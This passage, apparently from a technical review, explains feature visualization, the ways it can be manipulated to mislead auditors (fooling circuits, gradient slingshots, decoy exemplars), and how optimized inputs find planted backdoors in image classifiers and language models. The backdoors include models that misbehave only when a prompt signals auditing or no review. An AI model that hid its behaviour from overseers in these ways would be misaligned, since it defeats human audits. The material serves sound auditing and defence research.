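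MACO's measurements also show the trade-off between activation and naturalness. The full method uses random crops of the image and adds noise at each step, which makes the result more natural. When the researchers removed the crops and the noise, the activation of the class output rose from about 5 to 11.7, but a standard measure of distance from real photographs also rose, from 208 to 325.

*VITAL* relies much more on photographs. It starts from a set of references, typically 50 photographs from the class being visualized or, for an inner unit, the patches that activate it most strongly. It records how activations in several layers are distributed over these references, then adjusts a random image until its activations, sorted by size, match those of the references. For inner units, it first multiplies each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit, so that grass behind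 an animal has little influence when the unit detects ears.

VITAL's images are much easier to recognize than MACO's. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, named the correct class for 67 percent of VITAL's images for a ResNet-50, compared with 13 percent of MACO's and 69 percent of real photographs. In a covering test with 42 people, accuracy on nine inner units was 95 percent with VITAL, 89 percent with MACO and 87 percent with the older recipe. The references again included no photographs. In another part of the evaluation, 58 people judged how well the images for inner units matched the units' natural exemplars, which treats those photographs as the right answer.

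The MACO images compared with VITAL's may also have been poor examples of what MACO can produce. Across 90 inner neurons, a MACO image activated the neuron more strongly than a photograph from the neuron's top 50 in only about 26 percent of comparisons, against 56 percent for VITAL. ResNet-50 assigned 29 percent of the MACO images made for it to the intended class. In Fel and colleagues' tests, which used a higher resolution, six other networks recognized between 82 and 97 percent of the images made for a related network. The settings appear to matter a great deal, and VITAL's lead over MACO might be smaller with better ones.

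Diffusion models offer a more complete substitute for p because they have learned to generate realistic pictures from noise. In one approach, a text prompt controls the generator, and the optimization changes the prompt until the pictures activate the unit. Zhou and colleagues give DiffExplainer and DEXTER as examples. This approach limits the explanation to images that a prompt can produce, so it may fail to explain a unit that responds to a texture without a name.

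Zhou and colleagues guide a diffusion model without using a prompt. At every denoising step, their method estimates the finished image, computes the gradient of the unit's activation on that estimate, and moves the image slightly in that direction. The aim is to sample from p(x)·exp(β·a(x)), with the diffusion model approximating p. They compared the method with DiffExplainer and MACO on 100 features of DINOv3, adjusting each method to produce similar activations. Four people rated how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 2.92 for the new method, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO, and two language models gave similar ratings. But a set of images can clearly convey the wrong concept, and the raters did not have to predict anything about the feature.

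It is still unknown whether the new images would help people more than photographs in Borowski's original task, because the studies mostly compare one kind of generated image with another.

### What the prior puts into the picture

A strong prior makes an image readable partly by filling in details that usually appear together but that the unit may not need. *VITAL* gives the example of the ImageNet class "agaric", a kind of mushroom. Matching all activations produces a whole mushroom, while weighting them by their contribution to the class leaves mainly the cap and its colouring. The whole mushroom is easier to recognize, but the researchers acknowledge that it may be less faithful to what the network uses.

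Another of their experiments shows how much of the pictures' content can come from the references. They added photographs from other classes to the reference set for a ResNet-50. With 20 such photographs, CLIP's recognition rate fell from 67 to 47 percent, but ResNet-50, the network the pictures were meant to explain, still assigned 99.9 percent of them to the intended class.

Zhou and colleagues found something similar when they added a second influence to their sampler, a score for how well the picture fits a fixed text. In four pictures, the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18 while the text score rose from about 4 to 41, and the subject matter changed with it. Many different images can activate the same unit equally strongly, and the rest of the procedure determines which one appears. The researchers could see the text's effect because they had chosen the text themselves. When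 the other influence is a diffusion model trained on photographs, it is harder to tell which details are there because of the unit.

The prior can also hide part of what a unit responds to. In the formula for q*, an image with p(x) = 0 has probability zero however small b becomes. The natural data for the toy unit ReLU(x1 + 10·x2) never contain x2, so no setting of b would produce an input that reveals the unit's response to x2. A diffusion model rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero, but the effect is similar for patterns to which it assigns very low probability. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss evidence that looks unnatural but still influences the model. Fel and colleagues similarly note that a MACO visualization may have to depart from the statistics of natural images to expose a spurious feature, and would then score worse on their own measures of quality.

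## Networks built so that optimized images mislead

Optimizing an image without a prior learned from photographs can reveal responses that the prior would hide, but the image may also show something that doesn't affect how the network processes photographs. Geirhos and colleagues built networks in which this is certain to happen. They call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing the unit's behaviour on the relevant test data.

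The researchers imagine a company that wants to hide some of its model's behaviour from a regulator. The company can alter the network however it likes, and the regulator inspects it with a standard feature visualization method. The researchers don't know whether this will ever happen, and offer the networks mainly as a proof of concept.

### A circuit that treats optimized images differently

One construction starts with two units in the last layer of InceptionV1. Unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. The goal is a new unit, A, that responds to feathers in photographs but has a donut as its optimized image. This takes three more units, B, C and E, for a circuit of six:

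1. E classifies the input image. Its output z is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimized image.
2. B takes the donut activation x and computes max(0, x − k·z), where k is a constant at least as large as any activation of D or F.
3. C takes the feather activation y and computes max(0, y + k·z − k).
4. A adds B and C.

Suppose k is 100, and a photograph of a bird gives x = 2 and y = 20. Then B is max(0, 2 − 100) = 0, C is max(0, 20 + 100 − 100) = 20, and A is 20, the same as F. During optimization z is 0, so B equals x, C is max(0, y − 100) = 0, and A equals D. The gradient passes only through B, so each step changes the image exactly as optimizing the donut unit would.

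This works only if E recognizes every stage of the search, from the initial noise to the finished picture. The researchers ran 35 optimizations for each of 1,000 class units and saved 15 stages of each run. They trained a small convolutional network on 472,500 of these images and about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. The network was right 99.49 percent of the time on a test set that included optimized images for other units.

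They then gave every last-layer unit its own circuit, so that each one displayed the picture of the unit 100 places away. InceptionV1's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146 to 68.744 percent, a loss caused by the classifier's occasional mistakes. When the researchers replaced D with a filter copied from the Mona Lisa, the optimized image showed a distorted Mona Lisa instead of another unit's picture.

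Changing how the images are optimized might not protect a regulator from being misled. When the researchers switched off all the random shifts, rotations and rescalings, which changes the optimized images considerably, E recognized them just as well. E also reached 99.19 percent accuracy with optimized images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, although E had not been trained on any from that network. On photographs of objects that belong to no ImageNet class, the altered InceptionV1 gave the same answer as the original 98.62 percent of the time.

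Reading the wiring is a better defence. The circuit adds conspicuous parts, and D and F keep their original pictures.

The trick works because the inputs used to inspect the network are easy to distinguish from real data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the same weakness in LIME and KernelSHAP, which explain a single prediction by querying the model on altered copies of the input. If the model behaves differently on those unnatural copies, the explanation can fail to show what it does on real data.

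### Units that stay silent on photographs

The other construction needs no classifier because it exploits the gap between a unit's activations on optimized images and on photographs. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) shows this gap in a model that predicts brain activity. For a face-selective brain area, the predicted response to an optimized image was about four times as large as the predicted response to a photograph of a face.

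Geirhos and colleagues took a layer of ResNet-50 and added an extra filter to each unit. The filter combines the unit's own weights with strong weights for an unrelated pattern, and a negative constant keeps it at zero on photographs. If y is the unit's original activation and p is the amount of the unrelated pattern in the image, a simplified version of the new output is

y + max(0, y + 10p − 1),

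where photographs have p = 0 and y between 0 and 1. The added term is then zero for every photograph. Optimization begins by raising y in the usual way. Once y passes 1, the added term switches on, and from then on the output rises by 10 for each unit of p but only by 2 for each unit of y. The search therefore mostly fills the image with the unrelated pattern. The toy unit ReLU(x1 + 10·x2) had a steep direction left over from before training, whereas here someone has chosen the direction on purpose.

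All 512 units in the layer ended up with nearly identical optimized images, and the network's accuracy did not change. Starting the optimization from a photograph instead of noise gave the same result. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was slightly harder to manipulate because its activations on photographs and on optimized images overlap. The added filters had to respond to a few of the photographs that produced the strongest activations, and accuracy fell from 63.92 to 63.78 percent.

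An inspector could stop the search while the activation is still within its natural range. The researchers accept that this might work against a particular manipulated network, but they expect an attacker who knew about the defence to get around it.

### Retraining a network to show a chosen picture

An attacker can also make optimized images mislead without adding parts to the network. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) did this in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* by training the network further, which changed only its existing weights. Their method relies on the search starting from a predictable kind of noise and passing through images that resemble no photograph. They train the unit so that, in the region between the starting point and a target image t, its gradient at an image q is γ·(t − q), where γ is a positive constant. A step of size ε then moves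 q straight toward t and multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − εγ. If εγ is 0.1, about 0.5 percent of the distance remains after 50 steps. Another term in the training objective keeps activations on ordinary images close to their old values.

The convergence proof covers only plain gradient ascent, but the attack also worked when the optimization used the usual random transformations. The researchers altered a ResNet-50 so that the optimized image for its wolf spider unit showed parts of a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball. The image included the eyes, the spotted fur and the green of the ball, but did not reproduce the whole composition. The network's accuracy fell from 76.13 to 75.13 percent.

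They also built a weapon detector on top of CLIP and trained it to label assault rifles as harmless. Before the attack, the optimized image for the rifle direction showed a rifle, which would have helped an auditor find the fault. After the attack, the image showed a penguin, but the detector still missed every assault rifle and caught 98 percent of other weapons.

Larger networks were easier to manipulate without reducing their accuracy. Among 16 classifiers of different widths and depths, the attack lowered accuracy by about 51 percentage points in the smallest and about 2 in the largest.

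The natural images that most strongly activate a unit or direction provide a simple check on its optimized image, because the attack is designed to leave activations on natural images unchanged. Based on the overlaps that Bareeva and colleagues report, about 91 of the top 100 images for the rifle direction and about 72 for the spider unit were the same before and after the attack. No penguins appeared in the rifle direction's list, but a Dalmatian ranked first in the spider unit's. The same check would expose the fooling circuit, because the photographs that most strongly activate unit A still show feathers.

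### Manipulated natural exemplars

The check fails if the attacker has changed the exemplars as well. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained AlexNet to change the exemplars for all the channels in a layer at once. One version of the attack lowers the activations of each channel's current top ten images. Another raises the activations of a set of decoys, such as 100 photographs of goldfish, above those of all other images. In the last convolutional layer, both versions replaced many of the top photographs, while accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The optimized images hardly changed. For one channel, the optimized image still suggested a cat detector even though most of the top photographs were of goldfish.

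The group also used the method to conceal bias. They retrained 200 neurons associated with people so that the activations for men and women had similar distributions, which made the galleries of top images look more balanced. The network's behaviour improved very little. The gap between the genders in how often it recognized a baseball player fell from 77 percentage points to 73.

It is debatable whether the goldfish are a false explanation, because they do activate the channel most strongly. The gallery is accurate about the top of the channel's range, and the mistake is to assume that the rest of the range is similar. After the decoy attack, the average rank correlation between each channel's old and new ordering of images was 0.65 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation), which suggests that much of the channels' ordinary behaviour survived. The strongest activations supply so little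 of a unit's total output that they are probably easy to alter.

The two kinds of attack can also be combined. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) introduced ProxPulse, which raises a layer's activations throughout a small neighbourhood around chosen photographs. Those photographs and similar ones then enter the list of natural exemplars, and gradient ascent moves toward the same neighbourhood. Most channels in the attacked AlexNet layer ended up with the same exemplars and much the same optimized image, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Agreement between optimized images and photographs therefore doesn't rule out a deliberate attack.

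Bareeva and colleagues object that ProxPulse preserves the network's outputs but doesn't explicitly preserve its internal representations, so it may change what the units do as well as how they look. The objection is strong for AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer, where the correlation between old and new orderings was −0.28, so the new pictures may be a fair description of units that have really changed. In the fifth layer the correlation was 0.75, which makes it easier to argue that the new pictures are misleading.

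ProxPulse left evidence of its manipulation in the network's connections. Nanfack and colleagues pruned the network to the connections that contribute most to one channel. With 30 percent of the connections left, the channel's optimized image looked like the original again. They then designed another attack, CircuitBreaker, that also changes which connections appear to matter. It worked on individual circuits but was less successful when they attacked several at once while preserving the network's accuracy.

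### A test on ordinary networks

Most developers have no reason to sabotage their own networks, so the more practical worry is that optimized images could also mislead by accident. Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that if an optimized image for "cat" explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate the earlier layers much as photographs of cats do. They tested this on an unmodified InceptionV1, using units in the last layer because each has a known class.

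At each layer, they compared the activations for two images using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two images put the layer's values in the same order. They calculated three averages: S_same for pairs of photographs from one class, S_diff for photographs from different classes, and S_opt for an optimized image paired with photographs of its own class. The normalized score is

(S_opt − S_diff) / (S_same − S_diff).

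The score is 1 if the optimized image resembles the class's photographs as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them only as much as photographs from different classes resemble each other. For example, if the average similarity were 0.30 between photographs of the same class, 0.20 between photographs of different classes, and 0.21 between the optimized image and the class's photographs, the score would be 0.1.

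The researchers estimated that a full comparison would take around 1,800 years of computing, so they used ten random classes, ten optimized images per class and a sample of the possible pairs. The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. It rose in the last third, closer to the output that the optimization was maximizing.

The low scores extend to middle layers that researchers describe as detecting parts of objects. A difference confined to the earliest layers would not matter much, since an optimized image can have odd colours and textures and still show a cat. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how the network processes natural images, and suggest that this may be why people predict units' responses better from photographs.

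To test whether any unusual image would do as badly, the researchers recalculated the baselines with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same kind of object still resembled one another much more than optimized images resembled ImageNet photographs. The difference between ordinary photograph collections is therefore too small to explain the result.

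The conclusion is still broader than the measurement supports. The largest layer contains 802,816 values, one for each channel at each position, and the correlation compares them position by position. Standard optimized images tend to repeat a feature across the whole canvas, so they could excite the right channels in the wrong places and get a low score. The test also records which units are active, but finding out which of them affect the answer requires interventions. Finally, the results are for last-layer units, so they don't overturn the evidence about the curve detectors, which are much closer to the input.

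Passing the test would not prove a visualization correct either. The researchers note that a realistic picture of a cow in a meadow could pass the test for a unit that detects grass.

Some newer methods try to make the network process optimized images more like natural ones. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph and exaggerates whatever excites the unit, and it reports that the network processes the results along a natural circuit. *VITAL* compares its images with the standard recipe's for five dog breeds, in the layer just before ResNet-50's output. The standard images gathered at a single point far from any photograph, while VITAL's fell in the middle of the photographs of the right breeds. This is encouraging, but VITAL optimizes its images to match the activations of real photographs, so some of the closeness comes from the method's design. The comparison also covers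 only one late layer, not the middle layers, where the standard images did worst in InceptionV1.

### What can be inferred from a maximum

A better optimizer would not remove the problem entirely. Geirhos and colleagues proved this by asking how well a user could predict a unit's activation on any input after seeing a perfect feature visualization. Let f(x) be the activation on input x, with the activation and every pixel scaled between 0 and 1. The user knows exactly the inputs x_min and x_max that give the lowest and highest activations, as well as those activations, f_min and f_max. The user applies some rule D that turns these four facts into a prediction g(x) for every input.

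One very simple rule is to predict the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2, everywhere. Its error can never exceed half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. The theorem establishes that no rule can promise anything better for neural networks in general. For every rule D and every network f, there is another network f′ with the same four facts, and therefore the same prediction g, such that

max over x of |f′(x) − g(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2.

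The proof needs only two functions of one variable, both with a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises linearly to 1. The second rises linearly to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5 their values are 0 and 1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The user can't tell whether the value is nearer the minimum or the maximum. A small ReLU network can compute either function exactly.

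More knowledge about f can help, though it has to be quite specific:

| What the user knows about f | What the minimum and maximum guarantee |
|---|---|
| It is constant, or a straight line in one variable | Every value exactly |
| It is linear in several variables | Every value in some cases, nothing better than the midpoint in others |
| It is convex (it never curves downward) | No rule can promise a worst error below a quarter of the range |
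| Its slope has a small known limit | In some cases, whether a value is nearer the top or the bottom |
| It only ever rises or only ever falls, or consists of linear pieces | Nothing better than the midpoint |

The result for linear functions depends on limiting each pixel separately. If we limit the norm of the whole image instead, the best input points in the same direction as the weights. Someone who already knew that the toy unit is linear wherever it is active could then recover its weights, 1 and 10, by multiplying the optimized input by the activation.

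The theorem is about the worst case, so people can still do better than chance in experiments. It shows that every unit people predict correctly has a misleading counterpart, but not that training often produces one. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions of a kind that training could easily learn. They leave open how often it does, because that would require a much better theory of what networks learn from real data.

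The theorem also measures the error at the worst input, while a user may care more about the average over photographs. The researchers say they could prove versions for average error, with constants that depend on the number of input dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions, so such a guarantee of failure might be very weak in practice.

The same argument applies to natural exemplars. Two functions can share their five or ten highest points and differ almost everywhere else. This fits the finding that people who had studied the photographs that activate a unit most strongly did much worse on ones that activate it moderately.

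The theory suggests that units closer to linear should be easier to interpret, and the researchers tested this using the earlier human experiments on 84 InceptionV1 units. They measured how sharply the gradient turned at the start of an optimization that began from a strongly activating photograph. People were more accurate on units where the gradient turned less (rank correlation −0.36 between angle and accuracy). Their accuracy showed no relation to how far the whole optimization strayed from a straight line (0.02). The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

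They still recommend feature visualization for exploration, where a misleading picture wastes only the time spent testing a wrong idea. They advise against using it to confirm an explanation, and consider it unreliable for auditors who did not train the model. They think adding natural exemplars helps, but may not be enough when the network's supplier could have manipulated those too.

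## Finding planted triggers that ordinary data do not contain

Exploring with optimized inputs is most useful when the behaviour an auditor is looking for never occurs in the available data. Researchers study this case by planting a trojan, also called a backdoor. They train a network to give a particular wrong answer whenever the input contains a trigger, and to behave normally otherwise.

Natural exemplars can't show a trigger that no natural input contains. On its natural data, the toy unit ReLU(x1 + 10·x2) behaves exactly like ReLU(x1). Likewise, if a trojaned network and a clean one had identical activations on all clean data, exemplars from those data couldn't be used to tell them apart. The activations of real trojaned networks probably don't match so exactly. Planting a trojan can change other parts of the network, so its activations on clean data may give indirect signs that something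 is wrong.

### Twelve triggers in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, built a benchmark around this problem. They planted twelve trojans of three kinds in a ResNet-50, which cost it 2.9 percentage points of accuracy on clean photographs:

| Kind of trigger | Example | How often it works |
|---|---|---|
| Patch: a small picture pasted into the image | A smiley emoji makes any image a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
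| Style: the whole image redrawn in the style of another picture | A jellybean style makes a piggy bank a "ruler" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature: an ordinary object in the scene | A fork makes any image a "cicada" | 31–43% |

For each patch or style, the researchers altered and relabelled 1 in 3,000 training images. For the natural features, they changed only the labels, using a detector to find photographs that already contained the feature, such as a fork. The argument that clean data do not contain the trigger therefore applies less strictly here, because ImageNet does contain forks. Someone who looked through the photographs that the network classifies as cicadas might notice the forks in them.

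The researchers first tried 16 attribution methods, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the network's answer. These methods need an image that contains the trigger, so the researchers supplied images with trigger patches and checked whether each method highlighted the patch. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures how the output changes, consistently beat a simple edge detector.

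They then compared nine methods that synthesize a trigger without any example of it. Four were versions of feature visualization, applied to the output for the target class or to inner neurons that strongly influence it. Most of the others search for a patch that makes the network misclassify the photographs it is pasted into. For each trojan, people saw ten images from one method and picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. A hundred people judged each method, and another hundred saw the images from all nine together.

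With the best method, people found the trigger 49 percent of the time. Combining all nine methods gave the highest average, but not by a significant margin. The researchers suspect that noisy, uninformative images sometimes happened to resemble the right option more than the wrong ones, which may have inflated some methods' scores.

### Why some searches found the trigger

Feature visualization of the target class did well when the search adjusted the weights of a small network that generated the image. It failed when the search adjusted the image's spatial frequencies, as in the standard method. Both versions maximize the same output, so the difference must come from the kinds of picture each search tends to produce. The other successful methods also had help producing recognizable pictures. Two used an image generator to make the patches. A third, SNAFUE, made synthetic patches and then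 searched about 265,000 natural images for ones that the network being studied represents similarly.

Inner neurons were less informative than the output. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognizes a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that pictures of single neurons add distracting features. Some of those pictures were also blank because the software failed.

A further difficulty is that the target class has ordinary features too. The most direct way to raise the score for "cicada" is to draw a cicada. This problem was clear in a follow-up contest, which Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. The same network held four secret natural-feature trojans, with a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant as triggers, and entrants could use any means to identify them:

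| Entry | Approach | Triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Natural images that resemble synthetic patches | 1 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Optimized images with a weak prior and a reward for variety | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | Optimized patch, then a caption, then a diffusion model | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Words that affect this network more than a clean one | 4 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Generated patches, with a clean network for comparison | 4 of 4 |

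The potted plant trigger makes the network answer "punching bag", and the SNAFUE entry's guess for it was boxing gloves. The carrot trigger makes the network answer "drum", and the entry's guess was a barrel. Both guesses look like normal features of the target class. Prototype Generation likewise found that maximizing the class score tended to hide trojans behind the stronger features the network had learned in ordinary training.

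The two entries that found all four triggers each compared the trojaned network with a clean one, which filters out most features that are normal for the class. RFLA-Gen2 also beat the 49 percent record on the original twelve trojans. An auditor who receives a finished model may not have a clean version for comparison.

Every method in the original study failed on style triggers, and the contest report still calls them elusive. Part of the reason may be that a patch can't easily reproduce a change to the texture of a whole image. But feature visualization fills the whole image and also failed, so this can't be the full explanation. The contest report leaves open whether the methods failed to recover the styles or people failed to recognize them.

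### Optimizing text

Text is harder to optimize than images because tokens are discrete, so a gradient step can't change a token slightly the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, ignored this restriction. They let the input to BERT, an early language model, be any mixture of its 30,522 vocabulary items, and optimized a one-token input for each of 924 neurons.

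The optimized inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the single word that activated each neuron most. They resembled no word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12 to the nearest one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. By comparison, "sofa" and "couch" score 0.67, and "sofa" and "unit" score 0.15. For 99.7 percent of the neurons, the word nearest to the optimized input was not the word that activated the neuron most.

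Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons do not encode words, and they call the optimized inputs maximally faithful interpretations. That description is doubtful, because the inputs are mixtures that BERT never receives in use, and the researchers acknowledge that they may simply be adversarial. The method worked better on groups of neurons. When they optimized an input for the 250 neurons that a word activates most, relative to each neuron's maximum, that word was the nearest one to the input in 67 percent of cases.

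Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, kept the input as real tokens and added a penalty for unnatural text. For a prompt t, their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maximizes

a(t) − λ · H(t),

where a(t) is the unit's activation and H(t) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability) that a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. Fluent text has a low cross-entropy. The weight λ sets the price of unnatural text, much as b did for images. The search goes as follows:

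1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, and choose eight values of λ.
2. Use the gradient to list the 512 most promising replacement tokens at each position.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced from the list.
4. Run the model on every variant, keep the best one for each λ, and return to step 2.

The method uses the gradient only to find candidate replacements, then chooses between them by measuring the model's actual response. The eight values of λ produce prompts ranging from fluent text with modest activations to gibberish with high activations.

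In the language model Pythia-12B, one neuron responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e." Prompts found with EPO show that the misspelling "exmaple" and odd combinations such as "i.e. for example" also activate it, some more strongly than the ordinary phrases. Optimized prompts with a cross-entropy of 4, close to the average of 3.7 for real text of this length, produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the best passages from 500 million tokens.

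This advantage did not hold for random directions in the model's activations. When Thompson and colleagues limited the optimized prompts to a cross-entropy below 6, scanning 100 million tokens of ordinary text did slightly better than the optimized prompts.

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) found a much larger advantage for optimization. On 205 sparse autoencoder entries, EPO's text activated the entry more strongly than the strongest corpus examples 95 percent of the time. GPT-4o, given those examples and a description of the entry, wrote fluent text that beat the examples only 17 percent of the time. However, Graham and colleagues accepted EPO text with a cross-entropy of up to 9, nearly five standard deviations above the average that Thompson and colleagues measured. The two studies also used different models and kinds of unit, but the looser limit probably explains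 some of the difference.

Some of the optimized text corrected a misleading impression from the corpus. The strongest corpus examples for one entry suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more.

### Searching for a password

Finding an input that activates a known unit is easier than finding an unknown trigger. Graham and colleagues trained three models to answer science questions incorrectly when the prompt contained "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". They then used EPO to search for prompts that made wrong answers more likely. The search recovered the one-token trigger in 5.1 percent of cases and never recovered the longer ones.

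Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, estimate that there are about 30,000^k possible triggers of k tokens, which is 900 million for two tokens and 27 trillion for three. A search that changes one token at a time can find a trigger among so many only if part of the trigger already has some effect. Graham and colleagues say their search failed because it received no reward until the whole password was in place. Li and colleagues also build triggers one token at a time, starting from promising single tokens, and report that they reliably recover the true phrases in backdoored classifiers. Their triggers presumably had some effect before they were complete.

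The choice of target also matters. Another model answered incorrectly when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it, and EPO never found such text by optimizing for wrong answers. When the researchers had EPO target a direction that separates prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, the text it found made the model answer incorrectly nearly every time. But they needed examples of the trigger to find that direction.

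### Audits that compare generated text with ordinary text

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, compared generated text with corpus search as ways to find planted triggers. They trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to take a direction as input and write text that produces activations close to it in the original model. They planted 48 backdoors, each a small addition to the weights that detects one direction and adds another to the model's activations. For example, the word "Norway" makes one model produce words such as "rage" and "hate".

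When a backdoor's trigger was a theme such as Norway or violins, 69 percent of the texts generated from the direction the backdoor detects revealed the trigger. The closest passages from a search of up to 10 million spans of web text did so 49 percent of the time. When the trigger was a three-digit code, the rates were 0 percent for generated texts and 5 percent for the search. These figures use whichever sign of the direction gave the better result. Counting both signs lowers the generator's rate for themes to 35 percent. Generated text had a much larger advantage in revealing what the backdoor makes the model output, which it did 85 percent of the time for theme backdoors, while the corpus search rarely did.

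Both methods received the backdoor's direction, which made the task easier than an auditor's usually is. Words like "Norway" are also common on the web, so the comparison did not test triggers missing from the data. The corpus was better for describing ordinary units. Descriptions based on corpus passages matched 71 percent of new passages that activated a sparse autoencoder entry, compared with 38 percent for descriptions based on generated text, which was less varied.

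Ordinary prompts can also reveal a trigger that they do not contain. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean model to imitate a suspect model's activations on roughly ten thousand ordinary prompts. They then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. One suspect model produced a Voldemort quotation when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. The difference between the models was 6.1 standard deviations larger on prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter than on harmless prompts, and 2.7 larger on prompts about obsession with other fictional franchises.

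This weakens the argument that clean data can't help, but only for triggers with a meaning. An arbitrary string has no related prompts, and Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect their method to find such a trigger using ordinary text. They also placed a few groups of prompts near the triggers by hand, so an unprepared auditor may get worse results.

*AuditBench* (2026) tested an automated auditor on 56 language models with planted behaviours. The most useful tools used other models to write varied prompts. Tools that inspect the model's internals sometimes helped, but the auditor did best without them.

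### What a failed search can establish

Searching natural data can put an upper bound on how often a behaviour occurs in data of that kind. If an auditor checks n randomly chosen inputs and never sees the behaviour, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, because (1 − 3/n)^n is about 0.05. For ten million inputs, the bound is about 3 in 10 million. The bound does not cover behaviour triggered by a password, since an attacker decides when to use the password.

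The more often an optimizer finds planted triggers of a given kind, the more a failed search should lower an auditor's estimate that a model has one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a one-token password. If each attempt has a 5.1 percent chance of finding an existing password and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts have a 93 percent chance of finding it. Fifty failures would then lower the auditor's estimate from 10 percent to 0.8 percent. If the password would instead have two tokens and the method never finds such passwords, the estimate should stay at 10 percent however many attempts fail.

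Real attempts may not be independent, and a single attempt is weak evidence. In 60 runs by Thompson and colleagues on the same "example" neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 depending on the random starting prompts.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can also set off a backdoor. An auditor may therefore find a working trigger that nobody planted, and blocking it could leave the planted one active.

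One way to avoid searching for the trigger is to test how easily the model learns the suspected behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, planted five behaviours that appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack, each with 100 answers per model, did not distinguish these models from controls. The researchers then trained a small share of each model's parameters on examples of the behaviour without the trigger. The models that already had the behaviour learned it faster than the controls.

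They also tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which nobody had deliberately altered. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that make it falsely claim to have run code, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5 percent of the trainable parameters, the model reached 64 percent of its fully trained score for false claims about code, and 0 percent for the other two behaviours. This is a different kind of evidence that supports the search's failure to find prompts for those two behaviours, but it doesn't prove that no such prompts exist. The method also requires the auditor to name the behaviour in advance.

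## Noise, masks and swapped activations as tests of what a network uses

Researchers usually test an explanation of a network's answer by removing what the network supposedly relied on. If it recognized a dog by its ears, covering the ears should change the answer. Deleting a word, adding noise, or replacing an activation inside the network follows the same reasoning. But these changes also create inputs and internal states that did not occur in training, so the answer may change because the network lost evidence it relied on, or only because the altered input is unusual.

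### Removing pixels and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) gave an early measurement of how much accuracy a network can lose because its inputs are unlike its training data. Replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent. Networks trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed. Missing information therefore accounts for only about 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost.

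This was a problem for anyone comparing attribution methods. The usual test was to remove the pixels a method ranked highest and measure the fall in accuracy. Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain instead:

1. Use the method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, in proportions from 10 to 90 percent.
3. Train five new networks on the altered training images, and test them on the altered test images.
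4. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random pixels.

Three widely used methods (gradient heatmaps, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients) did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine 15 noisy estimates for each image did much better.

Retraining changes the question, however, because the new network can learn to use pixels that the original ignored. The group's own artificial example shows the difference. Each data point had 16 features,

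x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10,

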